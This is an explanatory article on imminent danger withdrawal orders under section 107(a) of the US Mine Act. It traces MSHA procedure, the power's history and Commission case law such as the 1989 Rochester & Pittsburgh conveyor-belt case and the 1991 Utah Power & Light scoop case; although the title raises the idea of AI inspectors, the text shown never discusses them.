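# Imminent danger orders under the US Mine Act, and whether AI inspectors could hold a similar power

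## What an imminent danger order is and how an inspector issues one

An imminent danger order is a US federal mine inspector's command to take everyone out of a dangerous part of a mine and keep them out until the danger has gone. The inspector gives it on the spot, usually orally first and in writing soon after, and needs no permission from a judge or a superior. The power comes from section 107(a) of the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 (the Mine Act), which covers all mines in the country.

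On the morning of January 26, 1989, inspector Joseph Migaiolo found an unguarded tail roller on a conveyor belt at Eastern Associated Coal's surface facility at the Federal No. 2 Mine in Monongalia County, West Virginia. Miners had been cleaning up spillage on both sides of the roller while the belt ran. Migaiolo issued an imminent danger order at 8:21, and by 8:45 the company had fixed the problem by installing guards and teaching the miners safer ways to do the job. These times come from the 1991 decision that settled the company's challenge to a second order Migaiolo wrote for the same roller. Ezel, a legal research site, reprints the decision as *Eastern Associated Coal Corporation (FMSHRC WEVA 89-192)*.

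### Who inspects mines, and how often

Migaiolo worked for the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the part of the US Department of Labor that inspects mines. The Mine Act's term for an inspector is an "authorized representative of the Secretary", meaning the Secretary of Labor. Section 103 of the Act requires MSHA to inspect every underground mine in its entirety at least four times a year, and every surface mine at least twice. Congress listed "determining whether an imminent danger exists" as one purpose of these inspections, separate from checking that the mine meets safety standards.

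Mines that release a lot of methane, an explosive gas, get extra spot inspections at irregular intervals. A mine that releases more than one million cubic feet in 24 hours gets at least one every five working days. The minimum is one every ten working days for mines that release more than 500,000 cubic feet, and one every fifteen for those that release more than 200,000. The five-day minimum also applies where a gas ignition or explosion has killed or seriously injured someone in the past five years, or where MSHA finds some other especially hazardous condition.

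Warning a mine that MSHA's inspectors are coming is a crime under the penalty section of the U.S. Code, punishable by a fine of up to $1,000, up to six months in prison, or both. Inspectors also have the right to enter any mine. Under the *Citation and Order Writing Handbook*, MSHA's January 2025 manual for inspectors, an operator (the company that runs the mine) that refuses entry first gets a citation, which is a written finding that it broke the law or a safety standard. If it still refuses, it gets a withdrawal order, and after that MSHA may go to court for an injunction.

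A miners' representative, or any miner at a mine without one, can demand an immediate inspection if they have reasonable grounds to believe that an imminent danger exists. The notice must be written and signed. MSHA must tell the operator about such a complaint at once, but it withholds the complainant's name. If a miner reports an imminent danger in writing before or during an inspection and the inspector declines to issue an order, the miner can ask for an informal review and get MSHA's reasons in writing.

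### What counts as an imminent danger

Under the definition that Congress wrote into the U.S. Code, a mine has an imminent danger if it is reasonable to expect that a hazard there could kill or seriously injure someone before anybody can remove it. Several terms in the definition limit when an inspector can use the power.

The word *existence* means that the danger must be current. A past accident is not enough for an order unless the danger that caused it is still there.

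*Condition or practice* covers both the state of the mine and how people work in it. At Federal No. 2, the roller's missing guard was a condition, and cleaning beside a moving belt was a practice.

*Death or serious physical harm* sets how bad the injury must be. A near-certain sprained ankle would not qualify.

Harm can *reasonably be expected* without being certain. The definition gives no percentage, so the inspector must judge how likely the harm is.

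The phrase *before it can be abated* makes imminence depend on whether the injury could happen before the hazard is fixed. Congress set no number of minutes or hours. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (the Commission), an agency independent of MSHA that hears challenges to MSHA's orders, has had to decide case by case how close the harm must be.

In its handbook for inspectors, MSHA adds the assumption that work will go on as planned. The test is whether the hazard could kill or seriously harm a miner "if normal mining operations continue" before someone eliminates it. The inspector need not have seen a miner in harm's way, which matters at a place like a conveyor, where the miners may have stepped back by the time the inspector arrives.

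MSHA has something closer to a numerical rule for bad air. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health publishes, for many chemicals, a concentration that is immediately dangerous to life or health. When a reading exceeds that limit plus an allowance for sampling error, the inspector must issue an imminent danger order. A reading below the limit can still justify one. In the handbook's example, a miner has been drilling for four hours in air with 700 parts per million of carbon monoxide. He is dizzy, nauseous and uncoordinated, and his partner has similar symptoms. The drill has fallen on both of them three times in the past hour, and the fresh-air tubing has holes and blockages. The gas, the hours of exposure, the symptoms and the falling drill together make the danger imminent, so under the handbook the inspector should issue an order withdrawing the miners.

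### From the finding to the all-clear

Under section 107(a), an inspector who finds an imminent danger must determine how far it extends and order the operator to withdraw people from that area. The text in the U.S. Code uses "shall", so the inspector has little choice after making the finding. The area can be small. If the hazard is a single machine, the inspector identifies it in the "Area or Equipment" box on MSHA's form with details such as maker, model and serial number.

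An inspector who sees an imminent danger immediately gives a spoken order, which MSHA calls an "Oral 107(a) Order", and records it in the field notes as soon as practical. The statute has no separate provision for spoken orders. It requires the inspector to give the operator a signed, written order "promptly", and the oral order gets people out in the meantime.

The inspector usually gives the order to a foreman or manager. Under the section of the U.S. Code on posting and delivering orders, the inspector may deliver an order to any agent of the operator, and that agent must immediately take steps to carry it out. The Act defines an agent as anyone responsible for running all or part of the mine or for supervising the miners in it, so the inspector doesn't need to find a senior executive before the area is cleared.

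The Mine Act requires the written order to describe in detail the conditions or practices that make up the danger, and to describe the area that people have to leave. MSHA adds two statements. The first records who received the oral order, that person's job title, the time, the place and the reason. MSHA normally keeps names out of the narrative on its citations and orders, but an imminent danger order is one of four kinds of action where it wants them included. The second statement is "This condition is an imminent danger." The inspector leaves several boxes on the form blank, including those for the gravity of a violation, the operator's negligence and a repair deadline. A copy goes to the mine office, and the operator must post it at once on the mine's bulletin board. MSHA also mails copies to the miners' representative and the state's mine safety agency.

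Not everybody has to go. Section 104(c) of the Mine Act, in the U.S. Code, exempts four groups:

- people whose presence is necessary to eliminate the hazard, in the judgment of the operator or of an inspector
- public officials whose duties take them into the area
- representatives of the miners who are qualified to examine a mine, or who go in with someone who is
- consultants to any of these people

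The exemption for repair crews lets them enter the area to end the danger. It is fairly broad, since the operator decides who is necessary. MSHA narrows it when the air is hazardous. In that case, the order should admit only miners who are wearing suitable protective equipment and working on the ventilation or other controls. It must also require a second person to be present with backup equipment and the means to carry out a rescue.

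An order lasts until an inspector, not necessarily the one who wrote it, determines that the imminent danger and the conditions or practices that caused it are gone. Turning off a belt with no guard, for example, is not enough, because it stops the danger for the moment but leaves its cause in place. When the inspector terminates the order, he or she writes down what the operator did, and MSHA does not accept "It's been fixed" as a description. If the inspector has also written a citation for the same hazard, MSHA's computer system links the two, and the inspector must terminate the citation before the order.

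Terminating an order records that the danger has ended, while vacating it cancels the order, for instance because the inspector should not have issued it. A District Manager, who runs one of MSHA's regional districts, must approve before anyone at the agency vacates an imminent danger order. The operator keeps its copy of the cancelled order, which also stays in the inspection record.

An inspector needs no such approval to issue one. MSHA supervises its inspectors more closely for several other measures. They may issue a section 103(j) order, for accidents that call for rescue work, only under a District Manager's direction, and their supervisors must consult the district office before a withdrawal order is issued over a refusal of entry. Management gets involved in an imminent danger order only when someone wants to undo it. This lets inspectors act quickly, but it also means that some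 orders will be mistaken. It also protects the inspector a little, because an operator cannot get the order cancelled by complaining to the field office.

### Orders without a violation, and what can carry a penalty

Neither the definition nor section 107(a) mentions fault. An imminent danger can exist even when the operator has obeyed every safety standard, because a roof can loosen or gas can build up without anyone's neglect. The Commission (FMSHRC) considered an order issued without any charge of a violation in *Utah Power & Light Company, Mining Division*. The inspector had withdrawn diesel scoops whose drivers had a limited view.

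More often, the danger comes from a violation of a standard, and the inspector writes a citation along with the order. A judge can uphold one without the other. At the Cloverlick No. 1 mine, an FMSHRC judge upheld the imminent danger order because the inspector had reasonably judged the conditions dangerous, but found that the accompanying citation relied on too broad a reading of the standard on safe access.

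Because the order is separate from the citation, MSHA cannot fine an operator for receiving an imminent danger order. It can propose a civil penalty only for the violation in the citation. In 2001, the mining company Asarco relied on this rule to seek dismissal of two penalty cases. MSHA had put the citation and the order into one document each time, and its billing forms showed only the code for the order, next to the safety standard and a proposed penalty (in one case $486). Asarco argued that MSHA was therefore penalizing the orders, which it had no authority to do. Administrative Law Judge Richard Manning, one of the Commission's trial judges, agreed that MSHA lacked that authority, which he called "black letter law", but refused to dismiss the cases. He held that the penalties belonged to the citation half of each document and that Asarco, which had experienced mine lawyers, knew this.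 His order, which Ezel's *Asarco Incorporated (FMSHRC WEST 2001-123-M)* reprints, bound only the parties, but MSHA had conceded that it could not penalize the orders, so that point was not in dispute.

An imminent danger finding can still cost the operator money indirectly. When an inspector writes a companion citation, MSHA requires the inspector to rate an injury as "Highly Likely", the second-highest of five grades, and the gravity of a violation is one factor in the penalty. The basic statutory maximum is $50,000 per violation, before later adjustments for inflation. The inspector must also fill in a form that starts a review of whether the operator broke the standard knowingly or willfully.

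If an operator ignores an order, MSHA instructs the inspector to issue a citation for violating section 107(a) itself, which can carry a penalty. The agency reviews each of these citations for a "special assessment", in which it sets the amount without its usual penalty tables. The Secretary of Labor can also ask a federal district court for an injunction. An operator that knowingly disobeys an order commits a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $250,000, up to a year in prison, or both. After an earlier conviction under the Act, the maximums rise to $500,000 and five years. If the operator is a corporation, the U.S. Code extends the same punishments to any director, officer or agent who knowingly authorized, ordered or carried out the disobedience, which can include a foreman who sends a crew back in.

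### Other orders that clear a mine

Inspectors have several other ways to order miners out of part of a mine, most of which depend on the operator's record. Two terms help explain them. A *significant and substantial* violation is reasonably likely to lead to a reasonably serious injury, which is a lower standard than imminent danger. An *unwarrantable failure* is a violation that results from aggravated conduct, which is worse than ordinary negligence, such as leaving a known hazard uncorrected for several shifts.

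| Order | What sets it off | Who must leave | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107(a), imminent danger | A danger that could kill or seriously harm someone before its removal | Everyone in the area of the danger, apart from the exempt groups | An inspector finds the danger and its cause gone |
| 103(k), accident | An accident has happened and an inspector is at the mine | Whoever the inspector thinks must go for safety's sake | The area returns to normal under a plan that MSHA has approved |
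| 104(b), failure to abate | The operator has missed the deadline for correcting a violation and has no good case for an extension | Everyone in the affected area, with the same exemptions | An inspector finds the violation corrected |
| 104(d), unwarrantable failure | A second unwarrantable failure within 90 days of a citation for a significant and substantial one; then similar violations until an inspection finds none | As for 104(b) | As for 104(b) |
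| 104(e), pattern of violations | A significant and substantial violation within 90 days of a formal notice that the mine has a pattern of them; then each further one until an inspection of the whole mine finds none | As for 104(b) | As for 104(b) |
| 104(g), untrained miner | A miner lacks the required safety training | That miner | An inspector determines that the miner has had the training |
| 107(b), danger that technology cannot remove | Conditions that may become an imminent danger and that existing technology cannot effectively correct | Everyone in the affected area, with the same exemptions | The Secretary finds the conditions corrected, after a public hearing |

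An inspector can issue an imminent danger order under section 107(a) because of the hazard alone, whereas the section 104 orders in the table all require a breach of a safety standard, a deadline or a training rule. The Commission can grant temporary relief from a section 104 order, but neither it nor a court may do so for an imminent danger order. The operator has 30 days to challenge an imminent danger order.

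Section 107(b) covers a mine that is not yet in imminent danger but may be heading there because of conditions with no known technical fix. An inspector who finds such conditions cannot clear the area, but gives the operator a notice and sends a copy to the Secretary. The Secretary then investigates, hears from the operator and the miners, and holds a public hearing if any interested party asks for one. Only then can the Secretary order people out. Under section 107(a), by contrast, an inspector can act alone because the danger is already present. MSHA's inspectors rarely use the 107(b) procedure, and they must consult the agency's head of enforcement before they do.

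More than one order can apply to the same hazard, though Eastern Associated Coal disputed this. At Federal No. 2, Migaiolo had issued a 104(d) order along with the imminent danger order because the missing guard was a repeat violation. The company accepted that the danger had been imminent and the failure unwarrantable, but it objected to receiving both orders. Under the last sentence of section 107(a), an imminent danger order does not rule out a *citation*, and Eastern argued that by naming citations Congress had excluded further withdrawal orders. It also noted that 104(d) refers to violations that "do not cause imminent danger", and argued that a second order would protect nobody because the miners were already out.

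The Commission rejected all of these arguments in June 1991 and affirmed a penalty of $1,500. It read the sentence about citations as allowing them without ruling out other orders. It read the phrase in 104(d) to mean that a violation *need not* create an imminent danger, not that it cannot create one. The second order also served a purpose, because a mine that receives a 104(d) order stays exposed to more of them until it passes a clean inspection. This keeps pressure on the company long after the guard is back on the roller. On Eastern's reading, an operator whose misconduct created an imminent danger would have escaped that pressure, while one whose misconduct was milder would not. This last point seems the strongest, since it is hard to believe that Congress wanted that result.

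### Where the power came from

The Federal Coal Mine Safety Act of 1952 gave inspectors from the US Bureau of Mines the power to order people out of underground coal mines. The power covered only the danger of accidents that tend to kill many people at once: explosions, fires, floods, and accidents to the trains and hoists that carry miners. The Federal Metal and Nonmetallic Mine Safety Act of 1966 extended withdrawal orders to mines for other minerals. In the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969, Congress wrote the definition of imminent danger that is still in force, which refers to "any condition or practice" rather than particular kinds of accident. The only change since then came in 1977, when "coal mine" became "coal or other mine", according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

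The 1977 Act put coal and other mines under one statute and moved enforcement from the Secretary of the Interior to the Secretary of Labor. Under the 1969 Act, an inspector used a single order to clear the area and, if there was a violation, to charge the operator with it, which led to a penalty. The House of Representatives would have kept this arrangement. The Senate moved imminent danger into its own section and added the sentence about citations, and the final bill followed the Senate, according to the legislative history that the Commission set out in the Ezel reprint. Since then, the order has dealt only with the danger, and inspectors have had to charge any violation in a separate citation or order under section 104. Congress also made the order harder to lift. The 1969 Act required only that the imminent danger had ended, but since 1977 its cause must be gone too.

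## A miner under a moving conveyor belt: Rochester and Pittsburgh Coal, 1989

Congress kept the 1969 definition of imminent danger in the 1977 Act without saying how likely the harm had to be. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission addressed that question in November 1989 in *Rochester & Pittsburgh Coal Company v. Secretary of Labor*, a case about a plumber who had spent eight to ten seconds under a running conveyor belt. The Commission read the definition about as broadly as its words allow.

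On February 25, 1988, Robert Coy was repairing a leaking water pipe at the company's Greenwich No. 2 Mine in Pennsylvania. The pipe ran directly beneath a belt that carried coal from the working sections. Coy and his crew finished the repair and started the belt. Then he noticed the pipe was sagging, and he walked under the moving belt to pick up a concrete block as a prop. Gerry Boring, an MSHA inspector, saw him stooping there and asked what he was doing. Coy said he was getting a block, and Boring immediately issued an imminent danger order.

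Eight to fifteen inches of soupy coal and other debris covered the floor. Boring measured 64 inches from the top of the debris to the edge of the belt, and Coy was 67 inches tall. He could not have stood upright on top of the debris, but if his boots had sunk to the solid floor, he would have had between five and twelve inches of headroom. The belt also sloped, so the gap narrowed if he walked away from the wall that held up the pipe.

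Coy came out at once, and a safety inspector named Joe DeSalvo talked to him about the hazards of working under moving belts. Boring then terminated the order. He also cited the company for failing to guard moving machine parts. Administrative Law Judge Gary Melick, who heard the company's challenge, vacated the citation but upheld the order. The Secretary of Labor did not appeal the ruling on the citation, so the commissioners reviewed only the order.

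### Four hazards, two of them accepted

At the hearing, Boring described four ways in which Coy could have been hurt:

- The belt could break, knock him down and perhaps drag him through a roller.
- A defective splice lacer, a metal fastener like a three-inch staple that joins sections of belt, could hang down and catch him.
- Fine coal falling from the underside of the belt could injure his eyes.
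- He could slip in the debris and touch the belt with a hand or arm. Boring thought that this could knock him over and seriously injure his head, arm or hand.

Judge Melick relied only on the falling coal and the risk of touching the belt. He found no evidence that the belt was worn or that any splice was defective. The company's mining engineer, Paul Enedy, had testified that the belt was in good condition and that any break would probably happen at the top, where it would not hurt Coy.

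Boring had worried most about the breaking belt and the loose lacer, so the order survived on his secondary reasons. The remaining injuries were also milder. Judge Melick thought Coy might break a finger, be thrown against a wall or suffer a serious eye injury. A broken finger is among the least severe injuries one would call "serious physical harm".

### Why the company lost

Rochester & Pittsburgh argued first that this was an isolated event. Nobody disputed that the mine normally switched off a belt before anyone worked under it. Coy had been under the moving belt for a few seconds and would not have stayed there, so the company said Judge Melick should not have asked what could happen if working under a moving belt was "not discontinued".

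The commissioners held that he had asked the right question. They asked whether the condition could have seriously injured Coy before someone eliminated it if normal mining had continued. How quickly Coy would have walked out on his own did not matter. They noted that the Secretary had consistently left abatement time out of the definition of imminent danger and that the courts had supported this.

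This is a slightly strange use of the word "normal", because normal operations at Greenwich No. 2 meant a stopped belt, and the commissioners assumed that the departure from normal operations would continue. They had a practical reason to assume this, since an inspector who sees a man under a running belt cannot know whether he will be there for eight seconds or ten minutes, or whether he will go back for another block. The company's rule also hurt its case, because the commissioners treated the rule as evidence that everyone knew the practice was dangerous.

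The company also argued that the chance of a serious injury was too remote. Coy and another miner, Dennis Kopp, testified that there was enough clearance and they did not consider it hazardous to go under the belt there. The commissioners treated this as a question of fact, so they had to accept the judge's answer if it was supported by substantial evidence, meaning evidence a reasonable person might accept as adequate even if someone else would have reached a different conclusion. The debris made it hard to walk, and Coy's hands were close to the belt when he put the block in place, because the pipe hung less than a foot below it. The company had offered little evidence against the two hazards that Judge Melick accepted, and the commissioners affirmed his decision.

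### The three court decisions behind the test

The commissioners' assumption that mining continues came from federal appeals court decisions under the 1969 Act. At that time, the Department of the Interior enforced the law, and its Interior Board of Mine Operations Appeals heard operators' challenges.

The wording comes from the Fourth Circuit's 1974 decision in *Eastern Associated Coal Corp. v. Interior Board of Mine Operations Appeals*, which concerned a mine in Rachel, West Virginia. Debris had reduced the height of a passageway and two roof bolts had come loose, so the bolts could have struck people or vehicles passing through. The company admitted that this was dangerous, but it had pulled its miners out before the inspector wrote the order. It argued that a danger is imminent only if it is reasonably likely to injure someone before it can be fixed, and that nobody was there to be injured.

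The court adopted the government's test instead. Under that test, a condition is an imminent danger if it could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously harm a miner, assuming normal mining went ahead in the area before the danger was eliminated. This seems right on the facts. On the company's reading, any operator could have prevented an order by briefly clearing the area, then sent its miners back as soon as the inspector left. An order keeps miners out until an inspector has checked the repair.

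Later in 1974, the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court based in Chicago, considered a danger to many more people. An inspector had found float coal dust, which is fine enough to hang in the air and explode, along about 7,200 feet of conveyor belts at a Freeman Coal mine. His order lasted 26 hours. The 80 men at work stopped mining and spread rock dust to make the coal dust safe. Freeman pointed out that none of the dust was in the air, that nothing had ignited and that the inspector had found no concentration of methane. It wanted imminent danger limited to extreme cases with an immediate threat of catastrophe.

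Pell (1974), in *Freeman Coal Mining Company v. Interior Board of Mine Operations Appeals*, gave two reasons from the statute for treating "imminent" as wider than "immediate". Congress had used "immediately" to describe the withdrawal of miners but not the danger. If inspectors had to wait until the danger was immediate, the accident would probably happen while the miners were leaving. Congress had also allowed repair crews to stay in the area, which would make little sense if the area were about to explode. Pell thought that often only an actual explosion could prove that one had been about to happen. Freeman's mine had a history of releasing methane, and running the belts made it more likely that dust would rise into the air and that something would ignite it.

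Old Ben Coal challenged three similar orders in the same court. On September 5, 1972, an inspector at its Mine No. 21 found loose coal and dust up to two feet deep along about 1,000 feet of belt, which the mine's own examiners had recorded on the seven previous shifts. At Mine No. 26 that October, dust was touching the tail piece of a conveyor, and a front-end loader was running nearby. In November, an inspector at the same mine found loose coal and dust up to 20 inches deep, a damaged power cable, and a shuttle car whose control panel was missing a bolt. Each order ended by the day after it was issued.

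Old Ben argued that coal dust was the most common substance in a coal mine and could not be an imminent danger without an actual source of ignition. Perry (1975), in *Old Ben Coal Corporation v. Interior Board of Mine Operations Appeals*, answered that an inspector could find an imminent danger without one if something could reasonably be expected to ignite the dust by accident before the company had cleaned it up and made the repairs.

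### Why the Senate rejected a percentage

The courts had agreed to assume that mining would continue, but they disagreed on how likely the accident had to be. In *Freeman*, the Seventh Circuit had approved an Interior Board test under which a reasonable person would have to think it "at least just as probable as not" that the accident would happen before the danger was gone. The Fourth Circuit's test set no minimum probability. Perry endorsed both tests and rejected Old Ben's proposal to require a "reasonable likelihood" of harm. These positions are hard to reconcile, since even odds are at least as demanding as a reasonable likelihood.

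In its May 1977 report on the bill that became the Mine Act, the Senate Committee on Human Resources "disavows any notion" that imminent danger can be defined by a percentage of probability (quoted from the copy on MSHA's archive site). The committee told inspectors and the Commission to consider whether the risk could cause serious harm "at any time", and to read the power broadly. It did not name *Freeman*, but it was obviously rejecting that case's even-odds test.

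The committee said the power was essential to protecting miners but gave little more detail. One can infer the rest of the argument from the court cases. Nobody standing beside 7,200 feet of coal dust can calculate the chance of an explosion in the next day, and an inspector who could act only when the chance of death was at least 50% would leave miners exposed to a 20% chance of dying. A percentage also doesn't reflect how many people an accident would kill.

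However, two sentences later, the committee described the situations it had in mind as ones with "an immediate danger of death or serious physical harm", which is close to what Freeman Coal had argued for. The commissioners in the Coy case quoted the committee's remarks on percentages and on risk at any time, but not this description. Congress also left "reasonably be expected" in the definition, and it is difficult to expect something without some view of how likely it is.

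The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission had been moving away from the even-odds test for years. In *Pittsburg & Midway Coal Mining Company v. Secretary of Labor* (1980), it reviewed a judge's decision on a 1974 order. The judge had applied the test and found that two damaged power cables were imminent dangers, but that loose coal and overhanging mine walls were not. The commissioners declined to approve the test but affirmed his decision because the result would have been the same without it. They promised to reconsider the question under the 1977 Act. In 1989 the Commission cited *Freeman* for its refusal to read the definition narrowly and did not mention its even-odds test.

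Without a number, people underground have little to guide them. *Imminent danger* (Eiter, Hrica and Willmer, 2018) reports on interviews that federal researchers held with mine safety professionals. The participants had no systematic method that mineworkers could use to decide whether a hazard was an imminent danger.

### How far the inspector's judgment counts

The commissioners also asked whether Boring had abused his discretion, a more lenient test than whether he was right. They took this test from *Old Ben*, where Perry wrote that courts must support an inspector's decision "unless there is evidence that he has abused his discretion or authority". Perry reasoned that an inspector cares only about safety, while an operator is mainly concerned with "dollars and profits".

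This is a weak reason for deference. Someone who cares only about safety has little incentive to avoid a mistaken order, which is a reason to check the decision afterwards. The commissioners left out the remark about profits when they quoted the passage. They gave a stronger reason of their own, that an inspector has to act immediately and needs considerable freedom to judge the situation to do so.

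Pell, who had written the *Freeman* opinion, dissented in *Old Ben*. He accepted that an inspector could close a mine without a hearing, but he thought that once the emergency was over, the government should have to justify what one person had decided alone. The majority had put the burden of proof on the company. When Old Ben asked for a rehearing, the majority moved partway towards Pell's position. It held that the government must first present enough evidence to support the order if the operator doesn't rebut it. The operator then has to prove the order wrong.

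In the Coy case, the commissioners deferred to Judge Melick on the facts and to Boring on the decision to act. It is not enough for a company in that position to show that another inspector might have let the plumber finish his job.

### What falls outside the definition

Taken literally, the 1989 reasoning covers nearly all serious hazards. If inspectors ignore how soon the hazard will end and do not need any particular likelihood of injury, almost any running machine within a miner's reach could count as an imminent danger.

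Old Ben had quoted Congressman John Erlenborn as saying in 1969 that a concentration of coal dust was no imminent danger. Perry pointed out that Erlenborn was talking about black lung, which takes 15 or 20 years of exposure to begin to show. It seems clear that such dusty air is not an imminent danger, because a mine can clean it up long before anyone gets sick. But that explanation depends on how long the hazard takes to abate, which the commissioners had just excluded from the test. Pell had considered it in *Freeman*, where he noted that so much dust would take longer to clean up. Abatement time has to stay in the test in some form, or the words "before such condition or practice can be abated" would have no effect.

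Lesser violations raise a similar problem. Since 1981, FMSHRC had required a "reasonable likelihood" of injury even for a significant and substantial violation. That is meant to be a lower standard than imminent danger, and the Senate committee criticized the Interior Board for once bringing the two close together. Yet the commissioners read *Eastern* as rejecting the need for a reasonable likelihood of injury before abatement. On that reading, a hazard could be too unlikely to hurt anyone to count as significant and substantial and still justify clearing part of a mine. *Eastern* did not require this result, because the dispute there was about whether to count miners who had already left, and the court could have settled it without lowering the likelihood of injury required.

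The best defense of the broad reading is that an order like Boring's disrupts little work. It moved one man a few feet and ended immediately, so it made sense to issue it on thin evidence. This defense is weaker for an order that stopped 80 men from mining for 26 hours, although the possible accident in that case was also far worse.

In practice, judges did not treat every hazard as an imminent danger. Judge Melick had refused to assume that a sound belt would break. On December 26, 1989, a month after the Commission's decision, Judge George Koutras vacated an imminent danger order about bulldozers working near coal feeders at the Emerald No. 1 mine, in a case that Ezel reprints. The Commission narrowed its test in 1991 by requiring the danger to be impending.

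## Vehicles with blind spots: Utah Power and Light, 1991

The requirement that a danger be impending comes from the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission's *Secretary of Labor v. Utah Power & Light Company* (1991). The case concerned two diesel scoops that hauled supplies and equipment at the company's Cottonwood Mine in Emery County, Utah. An inspector had ordered both scoops out of the mine because their drivers could not see much of what was on one side of the machines. He did not charge a violation because he could find no safety standard that covered the problem.

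Each scoop weighed about 20 tons and was about 30 feet long. The driver sat sideways in a cab on one side, looking across the machine, and had large blind spots on the far side. The scoops averaged about five miles per hour. They had run on all three shifts almost continuously since 1985, sharing the main roadways with about 26 small pickup trucks. In that time they had been in about 15 accidents, none of which caused a lost-time injury (one that keeps a miner off work).

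Eight of the accidents were collisions with parked, empty pickups. In the most serious accident, scoop driver Robert Phelps was carrying gravel in a raised bucket that blocked his view and hid his lights. He collided head-on with Larry Hunsaker's pickup at a dip in the road while Hunsaker was reaching down for his radio. The collision wrecked the pickup, but Hunsaker needed only first aid.

### One complaint, two inspections

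After a scoop hit another parked pickup in April 1990, the president of the union local wrote to the company about roadway safety, and the company replied with a list of changes. MSHA then received a complaint alleging that the scoops were an imminent danger. Inspector Fred Marietti looked at a scoop in May and interviewed the drivers, who felt they were in control of their machines. He concluded that safety depended on traffic rules, noted that the company had made the changes or was working on them, and took no action.

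MSHA's District Manager told another inspector, Jerry Lemon, to take a "second look". On July 12 Lemon tested the better of the two scoops on the surface. A man five feet nine inches tall walked alongside it, four feet from the side opposite the cab. The driver lost sight of him for 14 feet 8 inches, glimpsed him for about six inches, and then lost him for another 9 feet 2 inches, so the man was out of view for almost 24 feet in all. These measurements appear in the trial judge's ruling, *Utah Power and Light Company v. Secretary of Labor* (Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, 1990).

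Lemon then took the scoop underground and parked it as if it were turning into a crosscut (a passage that connects two tunnels) on the side opposite the driver. A pickup in the crosscut backed away from it. Once the pickup had moved a few inches, the scoop's driver could see none of it, even at 269 feet, only the glare of its lights on the mine roof. The driver saw out through a gap of less than three inches above the steering wheel, which Lemon compared to looking down a tube.

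The company parked the scoops at Lemon's request while he decided what to do. He looked for a standard to cite and found none. A manager suggested a meeting with Lemon's supervisors instead of an order, but his supervisor said that the decision was Lemon's. Lemon issued the order at about 2 p.m., citing one serious accident. The next day he interviewed five drivers, learned of the other accidents, and amended the order to include them.

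### Why the judge upheld the order

Administrative Law Judge Michael Lasher relied on the Commission's 1989 decision about the plumber under the conveyor belt, which had referred to a risk of serious harm "at any time". Lemon had testified that the scoops could kill or seriously hurt someone at any time if he let them keep running. Lasher found him persuasive and held that this was enough to show an imminent danger, assuming normal mining continued.

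The company mainly argued in its defense that it had already dealt with the hazard. In May and June it had put brighter lights on the scoops, lowered their fenders and cut back the roof at one of the worst dips. It had banned parking in the haulage tunnels and required parked pickups to show a flashing light. Pickups had to pull into a crosscut when a scoop approached, and drivers had to flash their lights and sound their horns at corners.

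Lasher answered that these changes "did not change the testing and measuring results". This is true but doesn't settle much, because a horn isn't meant to change what the driver can see. His stronger findings were that drivers did not always follow the rules and that a pickup could not always get out of the way on a bend. About a quarter of the pickups also had no permanent strobe light yet, so their drivers had to remember to put a portable flasher on the roof.

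The company also argued that Lemon's hesitation, which it put at two hours, showed there had been no imminent danger. Lasher thought such a rule would turn trials into arguments about an inspector's I.Q. or fatigue. The Commission later agreed with him on this point. That seems right, since nobody was driving the scoops while Lemon was deciding.

He gave no weight to the burdens the order placed on the company, which included a safety risk. Without the scoops, miners would have to move more supplies by hand, and the most serious disabling injuries at Cottonwood were back injuries. Neither section 107(a) nor the definition of imminent danger requires an inspector to weigh the new risks that an order creates.

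### Why the Commission vacated it

Four commissioners reversed Lasher on October 31, 1991. They first cited the dictionary definition of "imminent", "ready to take place", and then turned to the Senate's reports on the two mining laws. The 1969 report described a situation so serious that miners must leave "forthwith", without waiting for a formal proceeding, and stated that "[d]elays, even of a few minutes, may be critical or disastrous". The commissioners also quoted the phrase "an immediate danger" from the 1977 report, which the commissioners in the plumber's case had left out.

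The Commission said that Lasher had misunderstood the phrase "at any time" in the 1989 decision. He had apparently taken it to mean at any time in the future, but it meant "at any moment". The Commission held that the hazard must have a reasonable potential to kill or seriously injure someone "within a short period of time". It did not define that period in hours or days, and it repeated that an inspector need not calculate the percentage chance of an accident.

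The 1991 commissioners read the 1977 report selectively, quoting the parts that favored a narrow test, just as the 1989 commissioners had quoted the parts that favored a broad one. The 1969 report gives the 1991 decision better support. It justified letting an inspector act before any hearing on the grounds that a few minutes might matter, which is a much weaker reason when the hazard might hurt someone next year.

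The Commission also changed how much an inspector's good faith protects an order. Nobody accused Lemon of bad faith, but the Commission held that even an inspector acting in good faith abuses his discretion if he orders miners out when no threat is imminent, because abuse of discretion includes errors of law.

The commissioners accepted Lemon's measurements but thought they had little bearing on actual driving. The scoop in the underground test stayed parked with its blind side towards the crosscut, whereas a moving scoop would have finished its turn and the crosscut would have come into view. Drivers testified that they slowed at turns, looked for reflected light and, if still unsure, got out to check. People rarely walked on the main haulage roads, and those who did wore cap lights and reflective tape. No scoop had ever hit a pedestrian at Cottonwood.

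All of the accidents had happened before the new rules, and the drivers thought the rules would have prevented most of them. The company's safety engineer said there had been no collisions since the rules were introduced in late May, but that was only seven weeks before the order. At the old rate of about three accidents a year, the expected number in seven weeks was less than half an accident, even if the rules had no effect.

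The Commission did not discuss Lasher's finding that drivers sometimes broke the rules. This omission weakens its opinion, particularly since the coal company's rule against working under a moving belt had not helped it in 1989. In that case, though, an inspector had seen the plumber breaking the rule, whereas Lemon based his order on a test with a parked scoop.

The result still seems correct. The machines had run around the clock for five years without seriously injuring anyone, and the company had recently made them safer, so it is hard to say that a death could reasonably be expected soon.

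The Commission noted that Lemon could instead have issued a "notice to provide safeguard", which sets a transport safety requirement for a particular mine. If the company then failed to comply, he could have issued a citation or an order under section 104 and given it time to correct the problem. Both scoops stayed out of service until September 7, 1990, when the order ended because they had been modified. The Commission vacated the order more than a year later.

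### The line between imminent and significant

The commissioners worried that Lasher's reading would erase the difference between an imminent danger and a significant and substantial violation, which is meant to be less serious. If an imminent danger included any hazard that might someday cause a serious accident, nearly every significant and substantial violation would qualify. Inspectors could then clear part of a mine for hazards that Congress expected them to handle with citations and deadlines.

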